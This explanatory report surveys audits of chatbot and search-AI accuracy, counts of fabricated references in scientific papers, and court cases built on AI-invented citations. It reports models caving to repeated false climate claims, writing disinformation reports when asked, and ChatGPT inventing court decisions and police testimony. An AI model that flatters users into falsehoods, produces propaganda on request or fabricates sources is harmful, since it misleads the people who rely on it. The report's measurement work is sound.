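An audit that scores each fault separately can still miss what makes an answer harmful. The overview *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

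### Easy questions and hard ones

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of chatbot. In the EBU and BBC audit, leaving sourcing aside, an average of about 15% of answers had significant issues for the six questions that caused the fewest, compared with about 44% for the six that caused the most. The assistants had significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. An audit of the same assistants could therefore have reported a low or a high rate depending on the questions it used. The hard questions tended to involve changing numbers, complicated sequences of events or disputed opinions.

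Error rates vary with the task. DW describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in March 2025, in which eight AI search tools had to identify the source of an extract from an article. They failed 60% of the time, and Grok failed 94% of the time. That is a serious weakness in a research tool, but few people use a chatbot to find where a passage was published. In contrast, before the British election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions about the election. Gemini often declined to answer, while the other two were right 78% and 83% of the time.

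Older claims are probably easier for chatbots to check, because someone has usually published a correction by the time the auditor asks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* makes this point about a test built on verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. Most of the claims predated the test, so the same chatbots might do worse on breaking news.

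Audit results also depend on whether the auditor stops after one answer. *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. This seems to conflict with Queen and Zou's finding that models no longer tend to drop a correct answer when the user objects, but both could be true. A model that keeps its answer through nine objections and gives in on the tenth has eventually agreed, yet it would pass a test with a single objection. The 15-model result therefore doesn't show how easily users can get a model to abandon a correct answer.

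### Neutral, leading and malicious prompts

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online, tests a chatbot on ten false claims in its standard audit. Analysts put each claim to the chatbot in a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt, making 30 prompts in all. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets falsely claimed in June 2026 that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A neutral prompt might ask whether Ukraine bombed the monastery, a leading one might ask why it did so, and a malicious one might request a news report saying that it did. Analysts then classify each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. A reply that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

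Some chatbots repeat false claims much more often when asked to present them in a report than when asked neutral questions. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested voice assistants on 20 false claims. When asked for a radio-style report containing the falsehood, ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never complied. When asked neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on only one of the 20 claims (5%), according to Winsome Marketing's *When You Ask Your AI Voice Bot to Lie, It Often Will*. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports a similar gap for Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, in an April 2026 audit of false claims about the Iran war.

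A failure rate averaged across neutral, leading and malicious prompts does not describe any of the three. If a chatbot fails on 5% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 50% of malicious ones, its average across the three types is 25%. That is five times the failure rate for someone asking a neutral question and half the rate for a propagandist.

Critics have accused NewsGuard of writing prompts that provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says this is intentional, because some users arrive with an agenda and others want to mass-produce propaganda. This justifies including leading questions, which people who have already heard a rumour are likely to ask. Malicious prompts are also worth testing, but they measure whether a chatbot will produce disinformation on request. The user who requests a false report isn't misled by it, and the report isn't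 a hallucination.

In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies across all three types of prompt, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025). The Decoder notes that the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period, as the chatbots gained web search, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that the chatbots did answer, false replies rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than when non-responses are included. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increases in both false claims and debunks to web access and to developers' efforts to reduce refusals.

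By January 2026 the rate had fallen to a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The comparison is rough because NewsGuard had added an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek, and regularly changes the claims it tests. It ran its latest quarterly audit in May 2026, again with 11 chatbots and ten claims, but gives the full report only to readers who submit their details.

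NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that didn't use malicious prompts. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

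NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it opened with a direct and accurate answer, analysed the claim correctly and reached the right conclusion. It counted all other replies as failures. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the replies that failed than in those that succeeded. Anthropic, its developer, replied that it builds Claude to give accurate and balanced answers and to point out disputed claims, but this doesn't explain the pattern.

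### Before and after a fact-check

In a test published in August 2026, the British charity Full Fact asked several models about false claims in circulation, including fake images and stories about wars and royal quarrels, both before and after publishing its own fact-checks. The earlier answers show how a model performs when few reliable sources exist, and the later ones show whether it uses a correction. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that the models gave misinformation at both points and made dozens of major errors in all.

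This is a count, not a rate, so it can't be compared with NewsGuard's percentages, but it shows that publishing a correction isn't always enough. Chatbots can also cast doubt on good evidence. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv and wrongly labelled a genuine photograph of the fire as AI-generated.

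Full Fact got a more favourable result with different questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The main fault was that models presented old policies and figures as current. Several also gave the rules for one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere, which could lead someone to miss a benefit they are entitled to.

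Asking daily also showed that some answers changed from one day to the next. Most audits collect one answer to each question, so their results can't show whether a model always gets a question wrong or just happened to get it wrong that day.

### Answers from people's search results

People who search with Google can't turn off its AI Overviews, so unlike people who ask a chatbot, they may be shown AI answers they didn't choose to consult. According to a Google figure cited by Full Fact, AI Overviews have 2.5 billion users a month.

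The largest recent audit is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which used 55,393 trending queries entered between 13 March and 21 April 2026. The sites cited in the overviews were more credible than the other first-page results, but nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear among those results. About one in nine factual claims in the overviews had no support in the cited sources. According to NPR, a small fraction of these unsupported claims contained fabrications, while the rest lacked citations.

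Google replied that overviews sometimes combine several pages and draw on related searches the user never sees. This may explain why a true claim ends up without support, but it doesn't help a reader who follows the link and can't find the claim there.

The one-in-nine figure is a rate per claim, while the broadcasters reported a rate per answer. If an overview makes five claims, and each independently has a one in nine chance of lacking support, there is a 45% chance that at least one is unsupported. The same overviews could therefore produce a headline figure of 11% or 45%, neither of which would measure how many were false.

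An answer can be supported by its source and still be incomplete. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an October audit of overviews on medical questions, therefore checks both the citations and how well each answer meets criteria written by physicians. It cites an earlier audit in which the vast majority of overviews about pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards.

In NPR's experiment, chatbots failed to challenge false narratives less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries in search results failed more often. The chatbots did better even though the standard was generous to search engines, which NPR counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Among the AI summaries, Google's debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed, and DuckDuckGo's fell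 in between.

Google objected that many of the "failed" replies offered useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google has updated some of its replies. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they make progress harder to measure, because an auditor who reuses the questions next year may find an improvement that doesn't extend to other questions.

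### How many people see a wrong answer

Google's complaint about rare queries points to a gap in the evidence, because audits normally give each question equal weight however many people ask it. If nine in ten real questions were as easy as the broadcasters' six easiest, and the rest as hard as their six hardest, about 18% of answers would have significant issues other than sourcing. If the proportions were reversed, about 41% would. Google could help fill this gap by publishing how often people ask each kind of question, but its reply to NPR gave no such figures.

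The number of people who use chatbots for news doesn't measure how often they ask about a particular subject. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, but that includes people who ask about football scores as well as wars. A question that is usually rare can also matter a great deal. Few people ask about a monastery in Ukraine in a normal week, but many more may ask the day after an attack, when reliable reports are still scarce.

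Audits also can't show whether anyone believed what they read. For NPR's experiment, NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR's reviewers read that far, but a user might have stopped after the first sentence.

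## Counts of invented references in scientific papers

Published papers are better evidence than audits of chatbot answers, which can't show whether anyone relied on the answers. A fabricated reference gets into a journal only if the authors accept it and the reviewers and editors fail to stop it. In 2026 two teams counted invented references in biomedical papers, and their results differ by a factor of about 25, even though it looks easy to check whether a cited article exists.

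### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the larger count, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, archives published biomedical articles, and the researchers took a 10% sample of these.

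The researchers first searched for each title in two large academic indexes, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were real references, such as news articles or works whose titles the software had extracted badly. Removing the non-academic items cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

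Some real but obscure works still matched nothing. To allow for these, Zhao and colleagues compared recent papers with papers from before 2023, when few researchers used language models. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that earlier rate as the ordinary rate of error and attributed only the excess to hallucination. For example, if 1% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 1.3% did in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate for 2025 would be 0.3%. This method estimates how many references are fake but does not identify which ones.

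These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so the estimate for the year depends heavily on that collection's 0.27% figure.

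All these rates are far lower than the rates researchers find when they ask a model for references directly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that ten models, most of them now superseded, invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. Authors evidently find or check most of their references themselves.

Subtracting a baseline cancels out any fault in the matching that stays constant over time, but the rate of ordinary errors may change. If it rose from 1% to 1.1% in the example above because authors began citing more obscure reports, a third of the estimated hallucinations would be real works.

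Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models caused most of the rise. The rise appeared in all four collections, even though they store references in different formats, and was steepest from mid-2024. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher rates of hallucinated references. That correlation is moderate (0.44), and the subfields that adopted AI fastest may also have changed what they cite.

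The method can also miss fabrications. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for a rise in invalid case citations across millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Courts do receive filings that cite invented cases, but people also make many citation mistakes of their own, which can hide a small increase.

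### The Lancet count

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the other count in May 2026 as a letter in The Lancet. They examined 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Many references carry a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to a record of the cited article. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers retrieved each record and compared it with the details in the citing paper. When the two disagreed, they applied several filters to remove false alarms, then searched four databases for the reference. They called it fabricated only if none contained it.

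Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates evidently count references rather than papers, because only one paper in 277 (36 per 10,000) contained a fabricated reference in early 2026.

We can compare the two results by counting hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, or about 513,000 per 10,000 papers. If 0.27% of those are hallucinated, there are nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 25 times the Lancet figure.

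Much of the gap may come from references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay (2026). An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference would be counted only if a person or software had attached an incorrect one. A reader makes a similar point in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

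For the exclusion alone to explain the gap, about one in 87 of the excluded references would have to be fake, compared with one in 7,000 of those that the team checked. This large difference is possible if the filter excludes most fakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say the filter also accepts references with a DOI, the standard identifier for academic articles. If they are right, the exclusion probably explains less of the gap.

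The filters used to avoid false alarms may also have removed some fabricated references. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were in fact fabricated, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure how many it missed.

The rest of the gap could come from real works in Zhao and colleagues' excess. But their method can also undercount invented references. It accepts any reference with a real title, even if the listed authors are invented, and it can accept a title that appears only in other papers' reference lists, so a fake that several authors had copied might count as real.

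### How 17% became 0.14%

An automated count can be much less accurate than this. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrected one of his own counts by a factor of more than 100. He had reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He re-examined his data after a reader asked how this figure fitted with the rest of the paper.

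His program read the references from PDF files, and the extraction often lost the spaces between words. When a DOI ran into the web address after it, the program looked up the combined string and found nothing, and the result was recorded as a hallucinated identifier. The program also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the corrected count, published in November, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files, which gave him 9,281 references. Automatic searches confirmed 8,645 of them, and he reviewed 326 doubtful ones with the help of an AI assistant. He concluded that 13 of the 9,012 scholarly references he could check, or 0.14%, were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the January audit had flagged.

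İlter could have avoided much of this error by subtracting a baseline. Spaces disappear from old PDFs too, so his first program would probably have flagged a similar share of references from 2020, leaving little excess to attribute to language models. His corrected figure also has limits, because no second person independently checked his verdicts and he reached most of them without a separate search.

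### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were chimeric, meaning they combined details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one paper cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues. The reference gave the correct arXiv number but an invented list of authors, and it added "with GPT-4" to the end of the title.

A program that looks up the arXiv number will find a real paper and may accept the reference. If it compares titles instead, it will find a close match and may treat the difference as minor. Comparing authors should expose the fake, but only if the program has found the right paper. In İlter's audit, author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. The searches found no match for five whose titles had changed too much, and the other two were classified as variants of real titles.

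Genuine references can also look fake. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the listed authors did not seem to match the records. In 229 cases, the published paper was correct and the mistake was in the publisher's database. İlter found a reference that wrongly credited a Nature article to "Jo, A." The name probably came from software that mistook the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, for the author.

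Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. If one reference in 700 were fake, which is close to İlter's rate, a tool that flagged half of the sound ones would raise about 350 false alarms for every fake. The number of references it flagged would therefore not be a usable count of fabrications.

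### What people find when they check by hand

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched automatically for the references of 17,842 papers from language processing conferences, then manually checked the 2,950 papers with at least one reference that matched nothing. Only 295 of these contained a fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 275 made up 2.6% of that year's papers. Denny and colleagues found a similar rise at the main American conference on computing education, from three fabricated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

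The data from Sakai and colleagues also allow a rough test of the baseline method. The share of references that matched nothing rose from 0.44% in 2024 to 0.63% in 2025. With 2024 as the baseline, the excess is about 840 references. The researchers stopped checking a paper once they had found one fake, so the number they could have confirmed lies between 275 (one per affected paper) and about 800 (all the unmatched references in those papers). The baseline estimate is therefore roughly the right size here, though it could be three times too high.

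The table gives each count as the share of all references that are fabricated. The figures for the Lancet letter and for Sakai and colleagues are calculated from their published totals.

| Count | Papers | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine, early 2026 | 0.01% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing, 2025 | 0.06–0.18% |
| İlter | Surveys about language models, September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14% |
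| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% |

The two manually checked counts fall between the Lancet figure and Zhao and colleagues' estimates. They are probably too low, because Sakai and colleagues checked only some kinds of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. But computer scientists seem to cite hallucinated works more often than medical researchers do. The true rate in biomedicine is probably well above 0.01% but could easily be below 0.27%.

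The rate has risen steeply in all the counts that cover several years. Queen and Zou found that the newest models rarely invent references, but these counts end too early to show whether that has helped. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so the references in papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025.

### A few bad papers or many slightly bad ones

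Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread across many papers, so journals could not remove most of them by retracting a few papers. Among PubMed Central papers, the share in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.018 points. İlter found the opposite pattern in a sample of 50 papers, where two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications and 46 had none.

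The Lancet audit suggests that both patterns exist. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. The other 246 had at least three each, so they contained between 18% and 37% of all the fabrications. İlter's sample is too small to show which pattern is more common. Without the paper that had seven fabrications, he would have found only six in the other 49.

Zhao and colleagues may also overstate how thinly invented references are spread across papers, since some of the references they can't match are real. Sakai and colleagues found a fabrication in only about 5% of the papers they checked with a single unmatched reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Even so, two thirds of the papers with a confirmed fabrication had only one or two unmatched references, so invented references are probably still spread fairly thinly.

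The invented references in the heavily affected papers may have a different cause. In one surgical journal, Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references. This resembles the output of a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. An author with one invented reference in a list of 50 is more likely to have accepted a chatbot's suggestion without checking it. Topaz and colleagues did not determine the cause in either case.

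### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared researchers whose papers contained hallucinated references with others who published in the same field at the same time. They looked at the last author, who in many sciences is the most senior. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Small teams and people writing alone also had higher rates of hallucinated references.

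This makes sense because someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a famous researcher never wrote the cited article, and a large team has more people who might notice. Less experienced authors may also use language models more. By 2025 they had largely caught up with more experienced authors in number of papers, so the people most likely to cite invented works were also publishing much more than before.

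The names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any existing author. The existing authors they did match tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Men also received a slightly larger share of the credit from hallucinated references than from real ones.

In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, that a paper had cited articles that she and five other scholars had not written. The journal retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Richardson suspects that most such references are never discovered.

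Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also favoured prominent researchers, and they suggest that language models may be steering authors towards people who are already well known. This could matter more than the invented references, because real references are far more common. But inexperienced authors may cite famous names more often even without AI. The comparison they describe matched papers by date, field and length of reference list, which does not rule this out.

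### How many get past the checks

arXiv's moderators reject some manuscripts before they appear, although they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators therefore stop a disproportionate number, probably because careless references often accompany other faults. But they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references still get through.

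Peer review removes few of the remaining invented references. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. If some of these were real but obscure works, authors would have had no reason to remove them, so the survival rate for invented references could be lower. Journal prestige made surprisingly little difference except at the extremes, where the most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth had clearly higher ones. There was no steady trend in between.

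Journals also rarely correct these papers after publication. At the time of the Lancet audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Many of the papers were only a few months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. Some publishers have since said they are working on automatic screening.

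### What an invented reference means for the claim

A claim can be true even if its reference is invented. If an author writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites an article that doesn't exist, the claim is still true, and a reader can easily find real studies to support it. The invented reference shows only that the author had not read the evidence they cited.

Models are more likely to invent references on narrow subjects, where readers will also have more trouble finding another source. One paper in the Lancet audit, about surgical techniques for diverting urine, had 30 references that the team could check, and 18 were fabricated. The fabricated references named real urologists and fitted the topic closely. A surgeon could not have relied on this paper to show that anyone had compared the safety of the techniques.

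Chimeric references can also mislead by attaching real work to the wrong subject. İlter found a reference to ContrastiveMix, a real method for searching documents across languages, under a title about understanding speech that mixes languages. A reader who recognised the name might think researchers had shown the method to work on speech.

Editors and ethicists disagree about what should happen to affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz would retract a paper if the invented references were central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones.

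Resnik and Hosseini draw a similar distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. They argue that an invented reference may count as misconduct under American federal rules if an AI tool produced it, it functions as data, and the researcher was indifferent to the risk and did not check it. A reference functions as data when it directly supports the findings. For example, if a review concludes that seven out of ten trials favour a drug, and three of the seven don't exist, the real count is four out of seven. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would not function as data, because the measurements would be the same without it.

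This is more convincing than a rule of automatic retraction, but an incidental fake reference is still a reason to check the rest of a paper more carefully, even if it isn't direct evidence about the results. The two papers with the most fabrications in İlter's audit also had many other problems in their reference lists, and arXiv's moderators rejected manuscripts with hallucinated references disproportionately often.

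Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. People make such mistakes too. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, though many were probably minor. None of the counts described here tests whether the real articles support the sentences that cite them.

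The counts also don't show how often an invented reference accompanies a false claim. To find out, researchers could collect sentences with invented references and similar sentences with real ones, remove the references, and ask specialists to judge whether each claim is true. If the specialists rejected about as many claims in both groups, the invented references would mainly be a sign of careless writing. If they rejected many more of the claims that had invented references, readers would have reason to doubt such claims as well as the references.

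## Court cases, withdrawn reports and false statements about real people

An invented reference can stay in a journal for years because few readers look it up. In a court case, the other side has a reason to check references, and the judge often explains in writing what went wrong. Unlike a count of invented references, court decisions can therefore show who missed an error and what happened as a result.

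The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit against an airline, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm for both filing the brief and defending it. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

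### Who files invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 to find out whether they were really a problem. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The cases come from dozens of countries, but coverage is best in the United States, where court information is easier to get.

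Most of the people involved don't have a lawyer. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases in a copy of the database downloaded on 12 October; 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without lawyers can't use commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. Lawyers are better placed to check, but American cases involving them rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that even judges' own orders appear in the database.

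Invented cases are only the most conspicuous kind of error. Liu and colleagues divide the errors into five types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | The reference for a Pennsylvania decision led to one from New York |
| The page is wrong | The case is real, but the cited page does not support the point |
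| The quotation is wrong | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted words that the cited Supreme Court decision does not contain |
| The case does not support the claim | A lawyer cited a real case for a rule about defamation that it never discusses |

Anyone with a legal database can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes errors that are even harder to notice because they look like ordinary legal writing, such as relying on a decision that a higher court has set aside or conceding a point the client could have won.

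Removing fake quotations or citations from a brief can make its other errors harder to find. In January 2026, defendants in a Delaware case complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version had no quotation marks around the disputed passages but still misdescribed the cases. In an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had depended on them, which the court called a cover-up.

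### What courts do about it

Many entries in the database record only a warning. Vaquill found that of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 gave a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest, in the Oregon case, was about $110,000. The sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so they are a poor measure of how severely judges punish the error itself.

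A lawyer's response after someone spots the error can matter as much as the error. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for his fake citations served a 90-day suspension. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

When a lawyer files a brief containing false information, the client may have more to lose than the lawyer. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief he had written for a client appealing a murder conviction. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the brief contained made-up police testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Searching a database of published decisions wouldn't expose the invented testimony, because the only way to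 check testimony is to read the trial record.

If a lawyer files 20 citations without checking them, the opposing lawyer has to look them up and bill a client for the time, and a judge's clerk may then look them up again. American judges have called this an enormous waste of their resources, according to Liu and colleagues.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, the fourth quarter had 117, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

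The fall may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks, because some cases are found late. If 117 of the 2,334 cases date from the fourth quarter, the other 2,217 are older. The database listed only 2,184 cases on 10 October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 of the older cases after that date. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

Both *Commit or Abstain?* and Liu and colleagues describe the number of cases as still growing. Liu and colleagues plot a cumulative total, which rises even in a year with fewer new cases than the last.

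They also ran an experiment that casts some doubt on whether better models are the whole explanation. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation carried the same independent risk, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation with that version of GPT-4o and a 74% chance with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

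Queen and Zou's results suggest that models released since then do better. But a judge may rule months after a lawyer files a brief, so many decisions from early 2026 concern text that older models wrote. Lawyers may have started checking more carefully after seeing colleagues fined. Judges may also be less inclined to write about fake citations now that such citations are familiar, which would lower the count even if the filings stayed the same.

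### How an error gets past several lawyers

An extradition case in England shows how a false citation can get past several people who could have stopped it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, was opposing appeals by people facing extradition to Romania. In 2025 it prepared a document that cited two cases that AI had invented.

A junior barrister for the prosecution repeated the false citations in a second document, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The court had the invented cases before it when it considered whether to let the appeals proceed, and nobody noticed that they were false. By February 2026, the prosecution's barristers had spotted the problem and left the cases out of their next written argument, but they did not explain in it that the earlier citations were false.

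The CPS eventually apologised to the court, then apologised again for wrongly saying that the other side had found the error. Its own junior barrister had raised it shortly before, the Law Gazette reports. According to Legal Futures, managers reviewed 78 other cases by the lawyer responsible and found no similar problems, which makes habitual carelessness a less likely explanation. Each person who handled the document may have assumed that someone else had looked up the cases it cited, a risk whenever several people share the work.

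The invented cases had no effect on the result because the lawyers found them before the hearing. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a second CPS case that came closer to testing whether a false citation matters. A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent 2024 decision, R v J, three times in her written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child. She later said she had meant a 2009 decision, R v JTB, but the child's lawyers argued that the legal principles she relied on weren't in that case either.

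The High Court called this "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles were correct in law, and the judges rejected the criticisms of them. As in scientific papers, an invented reference did not by itself make the claim wrong. The judgment does not explain how R v J got into the record or link the error to AI.

The British figures as a whole are similarly uncertain. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025. By October 2026 his collection had reached 100, but it includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that this doesn't show which group makes mistakes more often. If people without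 lawyers wrote 90% of the documents in these courts, for example, 64% would be a low share.

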